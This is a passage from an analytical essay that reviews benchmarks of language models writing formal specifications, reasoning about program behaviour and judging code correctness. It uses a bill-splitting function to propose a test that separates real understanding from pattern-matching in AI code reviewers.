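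The three strongest models failed on 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions of programs they had specified successfully. Le-Cong and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on surface patterns. That may be true, but the models sampled their answers at random, so they would probably also have failed on some of the original programs if they had tried them again.

### Errors of notation and errors of fact

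Syntax errors were the most common failure in FormalBench. Without examples, about a quarter of the answers weren't usable JML, and some were ordinary code comments. The share fell to 5% with worked examples and to 1% with step-by-step instructions. A model that doesn't produce usable JML may still have understood the program.

Specifications that used `\sum` and similar operators came next. In one of them, GPT-4o or another model had to specify a method that counts the 1s in the binary forms of all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's postcondition was that the result equals the sum of those counts, which is what the loop computes unless the total overflows. Verification failed because SMT solvers handle sums over a range poorly. An expert would define the sum as a recursive function and prove a few lemmas about it. The repaired split can avoid this work because the program keeps its running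 total in a variable, so the claim can be that sum = total.

Nearly 30% of the failures were postconditions, invariants or arithmetic bounds that OpenJML couldn't prove. Some of these were real mistakes about the code. For example, one model wrote that a method named getGcd always returns one of the numbers in the array. If the method does what its name suggests, this is false, since the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2. Models also often left out limits on the size of the inputs, so the arithmetic could overflow.

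For a verification failure, OpenJML reports only that the prover "cannot establish" the assertion. Le-Cong and colleagues define such a failure as a program violating its specification, but they also list missing information for the verifier as one of the causes. FormalBench's failure rates, which were above 50% for every model before repair, therefore include both false claims and claims the prover could not decide. The benchmark showed that the models of 2024 could rarely write JML that a verifier would accept, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they misread the code.

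### What newer models can do with loops

The low scores on loops are out of date. Most of the 110 Dafny programs in the study by Faria and colleagues contain loops, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together managed to annotate nearly all of them. Eighty-five of the programs come from MBPP, the collection of short exercises that is also the source of FormalBench's problems.

The comparison with FormalBench isn't exact, because these models wrote Dafny instead of JML and had comments, tests and the verifier's error messages to help them. But Faria and colleagues also ran GPT-4, a model from 2023, under the same conditions:

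| | First attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 96.4% |

Feedback roughly doubled every model's score, so some of the improvement since FormalBench must come from the set-up. But Claude Opus 4.5 did better on its first attempt than GPT-4 did in ten attempts. Syntax errors, which had been the main obstacle, appeared in 27% of GPT-4's outputs and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

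The proof remained difficult. Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,540 combinations of program and set-up to see what predicted success. By their estimates, each extra line of code lowers the odds of success by about 7%, while each extra hint that the verifier needs, such as an assertion or a lemma, lowers them by about 44%. The two programs that neither model solved compute prime factorizations and powers with a modulus, and the human solutions needed ten and four lemmas respectively. Stating that a factorization program returns primes whose product is the input is easier than proving it in Dafny.

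Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tried to keep this difficulty from affecting the score. Models wrote specifications in Rocq for the 164 problems in HumanEval, given both the English description and a correct program. A model then had to prove that each specification accepted all the known correct results, about 756 per problem on average, rather than prove that the program met the specification. A specification failed if the model could also prove that it accepted any of ten wrong results.

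Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed on 28.0% of the problems, GPT-5 on 15.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 14.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is still very hard for models, but their control suggests that the prover, Gemini 3 Pro, limited the scores. When it worked on specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, it proved all the correct results for only 30.5% of them. Gemini's 28.0% was therefore close to the highest score anyone could expect with this prover. Provers have since improved a great deal, as CoCo-Prover's results on CLEVER and Verina show, and the experiment would be worth repeating with a newer prover.

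The syntax results don't depend on the prover. About 22% of Gemini's specifications, 33% of GPT-5's and 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's failed to compile in Rocq, but Claude made almost no syntax errors in Dafny. So a reviewer's score can change a lot with the specification language, even when its understanding of the code doesn't.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Another way to test a model is to give it the code and a postcondition and ask for the weakest precondition. For the first version of split, with the postcondition "the shares add up to the total", the correct answer is that n divides the total. A model's answer can allow too many inputs, such as every n ≥ 1, or too few, such as only total = 100 and n = 4, which excludes valid inputs like 90 cents split among three people.

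King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025), in *FuzzFeed*, used a fuzzer to look for both kinds of input. They wrote 70 small Java programs, each with a loop over arrays and a final check that throws an exception if the postcondition fails. The model wrote its precondition as a Java method that returns true or false. The fuzzer first looked for inputs that the precondition accepted but that made the program fail, and later for inputs that the precondition rejected although the program ran without error. Whatever it found went back to the model with a request for a correction. At the end, the researchers compared each precondition with the right answer by hand. These are the average shares of correct answers over five runs:

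| Programs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with fuzzing | o4-mini | o4-mini with fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 whose precondition concerns some element of an array | 55.0% | 83.0% | 93.0% | 100% |
| 36 whose precondition concerns every element | 72.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 8 that involve sorting | 35.0% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 6 that involve binary search | 70.0% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

One of the sorting programs copies array a into b and requires b to be sorted afterward. GPT-4o's first precondition restricted the lengths of the arrays but didn't require a to be sorted. After the fuzzer found a failing input, GPT-4o added that requirement but kept an unnecessary condition on a third array, c. The fuzzer then found an input with an empty c that the program handled correctly. GPT-4o removed the condition on c but mistakenly removed the sorting condition too. After one more counterexample,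 it restored the sorting condition, and the precondition was correct.

GPT-4o never solved three programs that swap two values inside a loop. Fuzzing didn't help much because random inputs almost never satisfied the very specific preconditions, so there were no counterexamples to rule out wrong answers. The stronger model, o4-mini, made a subtler mistake on one program, writing a precondition that was correct for ordinary arithmetic but not for Java's integers, which overflow. It made this mistake in all five runs and corrected it each time after seeing a failing input.

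Like the FormalBench results on loops, these results show how quickly findings about models' abilities change. A small reasoning model from 2025 found almost every weakest precondition without help. But the programs were short and artificial, and King and colleagues leave testing the method on real code to future work.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) tested how well 24 models write preconditions and postconditions for 40 programs. The models read English descriptions of the programs, without seeing any code, and wrote the conditions as Python functions. This resembles writing a reference specification more than describing what existing code does, but the study is useful because it scores preconditions and postconditions separately.

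Prasetya and colleagues marked the answers with tests because they considered proofs unrealistic. A proof would have to show that an answer is equivalent to the right one, which is undecidable in general, and many of their conditions were too complicated for automatic provers. For example, one precondition requires a string of properly nested brackets and uses a recursive function to check it. The handwritten tests missed some wrong answers even though they covered every branch of the programs. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, 32 of the postconditions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed, or 9.6%, turned out to be wrong.

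The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, but the preconditions in this study were simpler, so the result doesn't show that preconditions are inherently easier. Ten of the 19 preconditions were plain formulas such as "the list isn't empty", compared with five of the 40 postconditions. Another 17 postconditions needed an explicit loop or recursion, and most models failed on most of those.

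Only one of the 40 tasks went unsolved by every model. It asks for the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of its tests but also accepted runs of digits, such as "11". Many of the commercial models' wrong answers were almost correct in this way, while the open models more often returned code that crashed or no code. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

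Some preconditions of existing code can't be determined from the code alone, and a simpler formula doesn't change that. The division in split shows that n must not be zero, but whether a total can be negative depends on whether the callers use split for refunds.

### Methods from real projects

Short exercises leave out much of what makes review hard. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java, with about 30 lines of code each. Five models wrote postconditions from the code, its comments, or both. A set of postconditions counted as correct if it held throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it also ruled out every mutant of the method. Methods had more than 20 mutants on average.

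GPT-5 had the best completeness scores, but its postconditions were complete for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave correct answers most often. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct answers were complete.

The standard is strict, since a single surviving mutant means failure. It can be met, because Zhang and Zhai kept only methods for which they had a complete set of postconditions. But the model that drafted those sets had the rest of the repository and a list of the mutants, and experts repaired its drafts where necessary. In the code-only condition, the tested models saw only the method. The gap between correct and complete answers was wider for methods that depended on other parts of the project. Some of that gap may close when a reviewer can open the other files, as most AI reviewers now can.

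### Specifying code and approving it

A model can understand a program and still be unable to specify it formally. Xie and colleagues gave models English descriptions of programming problems and had them write the specification and the program as separate tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.5% of the problems but an acceptable specification for only 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program for 95.4% and an acceptable specification for 27.2%. A model that can solve a problem has presumably understood what the problem asks for, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the failed specifications.

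People have the same trouble. In a small trial by Faria and colleagues, seven master's students with six weeks of experience in Dafny tried to annotate simple programs, such as one that finds the smallest element of an array. They succeeded 42.1% of the time working by hand, with 15 minutes for each program, and 85.7% of the time with a language model's help. The students could probably have reviewed a function that finds a minimum even if they couldn't annotate it.

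Writing a good specification doesn't prove that a model reviews code well, either. The tasks tell the model to describe a program's behaviour in full, and the program is usually known to be correct. A reviewer gets a change to a larger program and has to decide what deserves attention. A model might correctly write "every share equals total div n" as the postcondition for the first version of split, but never think about the missing cent when asked whether to approve that code.

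*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* comes closer to a reviewer's situation because 903 of its 1,403 programs give wrong answers. These are C programs that people submitted to programming contests. GPT-5.5 and two other current models received the contest problem and the code, without being told whether the code was correct, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C to check. On the correct programs, seeing the problem statement as well as the code didn't increase the share of specifications that verified. A verifier only compares the specification with the code, so a specification doesn't have to reflect the requirement to verify.

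The researchers also turned the specifications into verdicts, treating a successful proof as "correct" and everything else as "incorrect". These verdicts were less accurate than those from HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the program's states in English and then decides whether the code meets the requirement. Counting anything short of a proof as "incorrect" puts the formal method at a disadvantage, because it marks correct code as incorrect when Frama-C can't prove a true specification. The comparison is also between two ways of reaching a verdict, so it doesn't show whether the models that describe code best also judge it best.

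SpecEval tested the same models on judging specifications and on writing them. GPT-4 was the best at both, but the weaker models ranked differently on the two tasks. Magicoder judged only 44% of the given specifications correctly, compared with 58% for CodeLlama, yet 64% of the specifications Magicoder wrote were true, compared with 55% for CodeLlama. The models were judging statements about code, though, not the code itself. None of these studies had the same model specify a change and also decide whether to approve it, so it remains unknown how well skill at writing specifications predicts skill at reviewing code.

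## Designing a test that separates understanding from shortcuts

Suppose a reviewer approves the repaired split and writes, "The shares add up to the total." A verifier proves the claim, and the billing team cares about it. The reviewer may have followed the loop, or it may have recognised a function called split, recalled what such functions usually do, and skipped the condition that distributes the spare cents. To find out, a tester has to change the program and check whether the reviewer's claims change too.

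A working definition for such a test is that a reviewer understands a piece of code if it makes true claims about what the code does, and those claims

- survive a rewrite that changes only the code's appearance,
- change when an edit changes the code's behaviour,
- support correct answers to new questions about the code.

A reviewer may word a claim differently after a rewrite as long as the meaning stays the same, and a solver can check whether the two wordings are equivalent. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and applies to particular code, so a reviewer might understand `split` but not a network protocol.

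One objection is that producing correct specifications requires no understanding. Hoare's rules are mechanical, so a short program could calculate the strongest postcondition of any loop-free function, and a solver could answer many questions about the result. Together they would meet the definition for the first version of split, though few people would say the program and solver understand what splitting a bill is.

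The usual reply is that no behavioural test could show more. If two reviewers would give the same answers to every possible question, evidence of any remaining difference between them would have to come from somewhere else, such as the inside of the model. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the definition uses "understanding" in a thin sense. That is probably enough for deciding whether to let a reviewer approve changes, because what matters there is whether its claims about the next change will be right.

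The objection is stronger against an actual test, because a test can ask only a limited number of questions. A reviewer that had memorised the answers would pass and still be useless on new code. So the test needs programs the reviewer hasn't seen, and questions it can't answer by repeating text it has been given.

### When a correct claim is a copy

For code without loops, anyone can write a strongest postcondition by transcribing the program line by line. After each assignment x := E, one adds the equation x = E, using a separate name for the old value of x if E mentions it. For the first version of split:

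```
{ total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1 }
q := total div n
{ total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1 ∧ q = total div n }
shares := n copies of q
{ total ≥ 0 ∧ n ≥ 1 ∧ q = total div n ∧ shares = n copies of q }
```

Apart from the precondition, the last line is the program with := replaced by =. It is true and rules out every mutant that returns a different result, so it gets full marks for both truth and strength, even though it could be produced with find-and-replace. At least one of the verified postconditions in FormalBench copied the program in this way.

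Loops make copying harder but don't prevent it. If the specification language allows recursive functions, a reviewer can easily rewrite the loop body as one and claim that the result equals that function's value, even if the claim is hard to prove.

One remedy is to ask about a consequence of the code in terms the code doesn't use, such as how many cents split loses. The answer is the remainder from Hoare's division loop, total mod n, which appears nowhere in the code. However, "total − n·(total div n)" is also correct, and it only copies the code. A solver can't distinguish the two answers because they are equal. The question therefore has to restrict the answer's vocabulary, for instance by banning div and q, or ask for a number, such as the most cents split can lose among seven people (six).

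Another remedy is to ask about a proposed edit. Suppose someone changes the first line of split to

q := (total + n − 1) div n

A test can edit a line of `split`, which divides a total among n people, and ask the reviewer whether it is still true that the shares never add up to more than the total. Repeating the new line doesn't answer that question. If the edit makes `split` round up, three people splitting 100 cents get 34 each, and the shares add up to 102. Some edits should have no effect, such as `q := (total − total mod n) div n`, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by always predicting a change.

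Some benchmarks already test whether models can infer facts that aren't written in the code. *CoRe* (2025) has 12,553 tasks about which parts of a program depend on which others. A similar question about `split` would be whether the total can affect the number of shares (it can't). Ten models tested on CoRe did well at identifying dependencies but struggled with tasks that needed deeper understanding and multi-step reasoning.

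In *CoRE*, a different benchmark with the same name, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked for the values of variables partway through a run. They collected 255 programs for 60 problems, with several equivalent programs per problem, and wrote 243 questions about intermediate states. When GPT-5 had to answer directly, it correctly predicted every output of every version for 84.6% of the problems, but it correctly answered only 19.0% of the intermediate-state questions. They call this pattern "superficial execution".

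That conclusion seems too strong. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5 answered 64.9% of the same questions. Claude 3.7, a weaker model, answered 61.9% without that prompt, although it predicted all the outputs for only 12.1% of the problems. GPT-5's 19.0% probably reflects the direct-answer format more than its grasp of the code. Someone who understands a program can also skip its intermediate states. For example, a person who knows that the shortfall is total mod n can find it without tracing Hoare's division loop. Questions about consequences are therefore fairer than questions about intermediate states, and every reviewer should have the same opportunity to reason before answering.

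### The protocol

The test presents proposed changes to a reviewer one at a time. For each change, the reviewer approves or rejects it, states the claims behind the decision and answers a few questions about consequences. Five controls make shortcuts visible:

1. Every correct change has a faulty version that looks equally plausible, with an input on which it fails.
2. Both versions also appear in rewritten forms that behave the same.
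3. Some programs come with unfamiliar language rules, which the prompt explains.
4. The reviewer commits to its claims before it sees any verdict on them.
5. The reviewer does the test once without a verifier and once with one.

In the repaired split, the condition i < r decides who gets an extra cent. Changing < to ≤ gives a good faulty version. It hands out r + 1 extra cents instead of r, so the shares always add up to total + 1. Swapping the branches then gives a rewritten form of each version:

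| Version | Line that sets the share | 100 cents, 3 people | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | if i < r then q + 1 else q | 34, 33, 33 | Approve |
| Faulty | if i ≤ r then q + 1 else q | 34, 34, 33 | Reject |
| Correct, rewritten | if r ≤ i then q else q + 1 | 34, 33, 33 | Approve |
| Faulty, rewritten | if r < i then q else q + 1 | 34, 34, 33 | Reject |

A reviewer that has learned to distrust ≤ gets the first two right and the last two wrong. A reviewer that writes "the shares add up to the total" every time is relying on what such functions usually do. Each of the four versions should go to a separate session, so that the reviewer can't find the bug by comparing them.

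Scoring each pair as a unit also helps, with credit given only when the reviewer both approves the correct version and rejects the faulty one. Approving everything then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% on average. Scoring each program separately would give both strategies an average of 50%.

### Faulty versions that look plausible

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the pairs need matching. It contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, and half the pairs are equivalent. Models had to say whether the two programs in each pair were equivalent. Of the 17 models tested, o3-mini did best, with an overall accuracy of 78.0%.

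On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini correctly judged 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. For o1-mini, the figures were 99.0% and 2.5%. The models mostly answered "inequivalent" whenever two programs looked very different. This shortcut gave the right answer on half the benchmark's pairs, because the inequivalent pairs came from different programs, while the equivalent pairs were heavily restructured versions of one program.

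A harder trial used a pair of programs that o3-mini had correctly called equivalent. The researchers removed one of the two calls that make parallel threads wait for each other, which lets some threads read data before others have finished writing it. They then removed the other call instead. Both times o3-mini still answered "equivalent", and it identified the problem only after a hint about the missing calls. The model's usual error was to report differences between equivalent programs, but it also missed a real difference when the code looked almost the same.

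The category built by deleting code is better matched. Its equivalent pairs come from deleting lines that never run, and its inequivalent pairs come from deleting lines that do. Models averaged 47.9% in this category, slightly worse than guessing, and the best score was 68.8%. In the version published later that year, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models and concluded that models often rely on how similar two programs look. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%.

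These models are old now. Wang, Miltner and Chen tested newer ones, but only on equivalent pairs, so their results don't show how well those models would spot a small difference.

In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues apply random sequences of transformations to pairs of programs, producing both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. A model therefore can't tell whether two programs are equivalent just by noticing that code has been rewritten.

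### Rewrites that preserve behaviour

Rewriting programs without changing their behavior can change many of a model's individual answers while its average accuracy stays almost constant. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked six small models to predict the outputs of Python programs before and after rewriting them. They renamed variables, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, turned for-loops into while-loops and unrolled the last passes of loops. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, no single type of rewrite changed any model's accuracy by more than about 8 percentage points.

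But the models often solved different programs in different versions. SemCoder, a model trained to reason about execution, was right about 48.0% of the original programs, but for 84.6% of the programs it was right about at least one version. If it had solved the same programs in every version, both figures would have been 48.0%. Its sampling was not random, so the rewrites themselves must have changed its answers. For a reviewer, the useful figure is the share of programs for which it is right about every version.

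Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested newer models on CRUXEval, a public set of short Python functions. They rewrote the code, and in a separate experiment they kept the code and changed the inputs:

| | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code and inputs | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Renamed variables | 94% | 76% | 98% |
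| Restructured code | 88% | 76% | 96% |
| New inputs | 97% | 80% | 99% |
| All ten new inputs right for a program | 83% | 56% | 97% |

GPT-5.2 seems to depend heavily on appearance here, but it also fell to 76% when the researchers kept the original code and inputs and only added instructions to track types and exceptions. It may have memorised the public benchmark in its usual form, in which case its 99% score overstated its ability. Default settings may also have allowed some models more reasoning than others, which could explain how the small GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2. A reviewer test should therefore include a run in which only the instructions change, so that the tester can distinguish sensitivity to code from sensitivity to prompts.

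The last row of the table is closest to what a reviewer's claim requires, because a claim covers all inputs. Spiess and colleagues argue that a model that truly understands a program should be right on every input. GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for 56% of the programs. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, that figure would have been about 10%, so its errors were concentrated in some of the programs.

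The test should draw on code written by people and by several families of models. Gao and colleagues found that models usually predicted outputs best for programs written by models from their own family. OpenAI's models, for example, scored 98.2% on OpenAI-written code. A company that uses one family of models to write and review code could therefore get a misleadingly high score from a test made of its own changes.

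### Unfamiliar rules

A reviewer that has seen thousands of functions like `split` has learned that `/` divides. Changing what the symbols mean can test whether a model follows stated rules or relies on habit. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. Its programs are in a small C-like language, and the prompt includes formal rules for how each construct behaves.

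In one variant, familiar operators exchange meanings, so + subtracts and / multiplies. Under those rules, `total / n` with a total of 100 and three people is 300. In another variant, symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual operators and keywords. The researchers first checked that models could match the rules to descriptions in English, and most did so almost perfectly. They then asked 11 models for the final values of a program's variables. Here are the results for three of them, using one of the benchmark's two sets of formal rules:

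| | Short programs: usual / swapped / new symbols | Large generated programs: usual / swapped / new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% / 7% / 86% | 15% / 0% / 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% / 79% / 99% | 55% / 17% / 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% / 98% / 100% | 69% / 39% / 47% |

QwQ 32B's fall from 98% to 7% is an example of habit overriding a stated rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show that the problem isn't inherent in language models, at least for short programs. On the large programs, which have a median length of 794 lines, even Gemini made many more mistakes when the symbols changed. Longer prompts may explain some of the drop with new symbols, because the unusual characters roughly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Recording every step and the rule behind it was harder still, and the best score on the short programs was 35%.

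In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler task, closer to code review. The model decides whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, names the rule the program breaks. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, with errors such as division by zero or a `break` outside a loop. They tested only models with downloadable weights, and replaced the unusual characters with single-token symbols.

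DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest models, scored 98% on short programs with the usual symbols, 71% with swapped ones and 88% with new ones. On large generated programs, it scored 90% with the usual symbols and 57% with either swapped or new ones. Across all the models, new symbols lowered scores on short programs more than swapped ones did, by a median of 32 points compared with 19, whereas PLSemanticsBench found the reverse.

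The choice of errors probably explains much of the reversal. Swapping operators leaves `break`, `continue`, the remainder sign and variable declarations unchanged, so division by zero is the only error that looks different. Programs with that error make up a sixth of the dataset, and missing all of them would cause a drop of about 17 points, close to the median drop of 19. New symbols also replace the words `break` and `continue`. The harm from changing symbols therefore depends on whether the question involves those symbols, and a single "robustness score" would hide this.

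Nobody reviews code in which + means minus, and a human expert would make mistakes with it too. Failing this control shows that a habit can override a stated rule, which is a weaker finding than a failure to understand ordinary code. A milder variant would be more relevant to reviewers. The prompt could state how the language rounds when dividing a negative number, and the tester could check whether the reviewer's claims about refunds follow that rule. *CodeGlance* runs a similar test with functions that models haven't seen before, and seven models did substantially worse on these.

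### Claims before verdicts

If a reviewer sees that the claim "the shares add up to the total" failed, it can weaken it to "the shares add up to at most the total" and then to "no share is negative" until something passes. The test should therefore record the reviewer's claims before running the verifier and score those, not later corrections.

Feedback can also lead a model to abandon a correct claim. Gao and colleagues tried a method that lets a model reflect on its answer and revise it. When the method wrongly flagged a correct output, models readily changed intermediate reasoning that had been right. Similarly, a reviewer that mistakes "could not prove" for a refutation may drop a true claim it had worked out correctly and lose credit for it.

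Still, an AI reviewer may well have a verifier in practice, so a test without one would underestimate what the reviewer can do. Verifier feedback helped the models in Wang, Miltner and Chen's study complete more proofs. Simply telling a model that its answer is wrong can also help. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska told models when a prediction was wrong and let them try again, and 14.7% of the correct answers from one model, GraniteCode, came with sound reasoning only after such a retry.

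Running the test with and without a verifier separates the model's own reading of the code from what the tool adds. In the run with a verifier, the reviewer gets a fixed number of attempts to check claims before committing to a final set. It could find a true claim by guessing repeatedly, so the tester should record the attempts and ask the questions about consequences after removing the verifier. If the reviewer has proved that the repaired split never loses a cent but can't say what happens when someone changes < to ≤, it relied mostly on the verifier.

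### A worked score

Suppose a reviewer, on its run without a verifier, sees 50 correct changes and 50 faulty ones. These numbers are invented:

| | Correct changes | Faulty changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 | 10 |
| Rejected | 5 | 40 |

The reviewer made the right decision in 85 of 100 cases, so its accuracy is 85%. For 27 of its 45 correct approvals (60%), the verifier proved the reviewer's claims, and they were strong enough to imply the reference specification. For the other 18, the claims were false, too weak or undecided, so they didn't support the approvals.

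A rate of 60% wouldn't be unusually low for older models. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanations behind correct predictions, and the experts found flaws in 13% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder and 61% of those from Llama 3.2. Both are small models, and newer ones probably do better. A flawed explanation also doesn't prove that the model guessed, since it may work out an answer one way and explain it another.

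In six of the ten wrong approvals, the reviewer made a false claim about what the code did, and letting it run the code might help. In one, it made an extra assumption that the specification doesn't guarantee, which suggests that it should look at the callers. In the other three, its claim was true but too weak, because it left out part of the requirement, and giving it the specification before the review might fix that. An approval can go wrong in more than one of these ways, so the scorer needs a fixed order, such as checking for false claims first. With only ten cases, the division could easily differ in another sample.

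The 85% accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. Another reviewer could have the same accuracy, approving 45 correct changes and 10 faulty ones, but give claims that support all 45 correct approvals. That reviewer would be much easier to supervise.

The difference matters most if approvals lead to automatic merging. Suppose that, in practice, one change in 20 is faulty and the reviewer behaves as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 changes, it would approve 855 correct ones and 10 faulty ones. If the system merged only approvals whose proved claims imply the reference specification, it would merge about 513 correct changes and send the other 352 approvals to a person. It would merge no faulty changes, because a faulty change can't satisfy a proved claim that implies the specification. This holds only if the verifier and the specification are both right, and if a claim needs more than a high mutation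 score to count as "strong". Claims about the first version of split can earn a high score even though that version loses a cent.

Rejections need the same scrutiny, since a reviewer can reject a faulty change for an imaginary reason. A rejection should count as supported only if the reviewer supplies an input on which the change violates the specification. Marinov and colleagues similarly required the model to name the broken rule. Their three best models sometimes recognised that a program was invalid but cited the wrong rule. In at least one of these cases, the explanation was right and only the rule's number was wrong. Asking for a failing input instead avoids that problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also compares reviewers' verdicts with their rationales and looks at which types of bug they wrongly accept.

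A hundred changes is a small test. If the 45 right approvals are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 45% to 73%, so another reviewer that scores 70% might be no better. To narrow the interval, the tester needs more original changes. Rewritten versions of a change don't add much to the sample because they test the same understanding again.

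## Whether Hoare-style reasoning makes a model a better reviewer

A reviewer can reason with preconditions and postconditions without running a verifier. For the first version of split, it might write, "After the first line, q is each person's share of the total. After the second, there are n such shares. So the shares add up to the total." Each sentence works as a postcondition, but the conclusion is false because "each person's share of the total" leaves out the rounding. A model rereading its own steps can easily miss this, whereas a solver given n·(total div n) = total can find a counterexample.

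The solver is the only independent check, because whatever misled a model the first time can mislead it again when it judges its own reasoning. But the models in Wang, Miltner and Chen's study seldom accepted a false step from their own proofs when asked to judge that step in isolation. So a reviewer might catch more of its mistakes if it had to state each step separately, even without a verifier.

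### Hoare triples in English

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *HoarePrompt*, had language models work through programs using triples written in English. One of their examples is

{x is a full name} x = x.split()[0] {x is a first name}

A formula could easily express that x is now the first word of the old x, but it would be hard to express formally that x is a first name. Requirements often contain terms like "first name", so they are easier to compare with a postcondition written in English.

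The method has four steps:

1. The model reads the requirement and writes a precondition that describes the valid inputs. For a function that should find the Nth Fibonacci number, it writes that num is a non-negative integer.
2. It goes through the program from the top. Given the current precondition and the next few statements, it describes the states that can result, and this description becomes the next precondition. At an if-statement it handles the branches separately and then merges the two descriptions.
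3. It adds the descriptions to the program as comments, mainly after loops, branches and return statements.
4. It reads the commented program alongside the requirement and decides whether the program is correct.

The second step is an English version of computing the strongest postcondition. Loops are the hard part, as they are in the formal version, and HoarePrompt handles them with a method adapted from k-induction. A proof by k-induction shows that a property holds for the first k passes of a loop, and that whenever it has held for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next. HoarePrompt has the model describe the state after each of the first three passes, then infer from those examples what holds after the whole loop. It doesn't prove the inductive step, so the result is a generalization from three cases.

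In the repaired split, sum is q + 1 after one pass if there is a remainder and q otherwise. After two passes, it is 2q plus the smaller of 2 and r, and after three it is 3q plus the smaller of 3 and r. A model that spots the pattern gets i·q + min(i, r), the invariant that a verifier needs. It might have guessed i·(q + 1) from the first pass alone.

Bouras and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A loop computes the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. A model with 72 billion parameters mistook this for the smallest difference between neighbouring elements when asked about the whole loop at once. Working through one pass of the loop first didn't correct the mistake, but working through three did.

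In another example, the comments helped expose a bug in a program meant to find the largest product of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. A badly indented line made the program update the best result only once, after the loop had ended. HoarePrompt added a comment after the loop stating that the result covered only runs ending at the last element. With such comments, Llama 3.1 70B found the bug in all 60 responses, compared with half without them. The smallest of the four models went from 0% to 11.7%. These results come from one hand-picked program, though.

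### What HoarePrompt improves

The main experiment used 645 submissions to programming contests held in early 2024, half of them faulty. Many of the faulty ones came immediately before the same person's correct submission, so the bugs were often subtle. The four models were open ones from 2024. Bouras and colleagues scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

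TP and FN count the correct programs that the model approved and rejected, and FP and TN count the faulty ones that it approved and rejected. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The invented reviewer with 85% accuracy in the worked score above would get 0.70. These are the averages over the four models:

| Method | MCC | Correct programs approved | Faulty programs approved |
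|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0.13 | 37% | 25% |
| Asking the model to think step by step | 0.14 | 61% | 46% |
| Running tests that the model wrote | 0.11 | 7% | 2% |
| HoarePrompt without unrolling loops | 0.18 | 68% | 51% |
| HoarePrompt | 0.22 | 71% | 50% |

The paper reports that HoarePrompt scores 61% higher than step-by-step prompting, 72% higher than asking directly and 106% higher than the tests. These are relative gains over very low scores, and HoarePrompt's own score of 0.22 is still poor.

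With HoarePrompt, the models approved about twice as many correct programs as they did when asked directly, so they rejected less good code. They also approved twice as many faulty programs, so their approvals were no more reliable. The table's figures imply that about 59% of approvals were right under either method, and the two rates were similarly close for each of the four models. Rejections became more reliable, with the share that were right rising from 54% to 63%.

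Approvals based on tests were right about 74% of the time, the best rate in the table, but there were few of them. The models often wrote tests with wrong expected results, so more than 90% of the programs failed at least one test, and the method rejected nearly every program. Still, running a program is an outside check, and the programs that passed had at least done what the tests required.

HoarePrompt used about 64 times as many tokens as step-by-step prompting. Without unrolling loops, it used about six times as many and still came second. None of the simpler methods used nearly as many tokens as the full version, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the structure. But more unrolling doesn't always help. On a separate set of 140 programs, the MCC fell from 0.262 with three passes to 0.231 with five, which used more than twice as many tokens.

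The method can also give feedback to a model that is writing code. On 100 contest problems, GPT-4.1 solved 37% alone, 42% with feedback from tests and 47% with feedback from HoarePrompt. With only 100 problems, the five-point difference between the two kinds of feedback could be due to chance.

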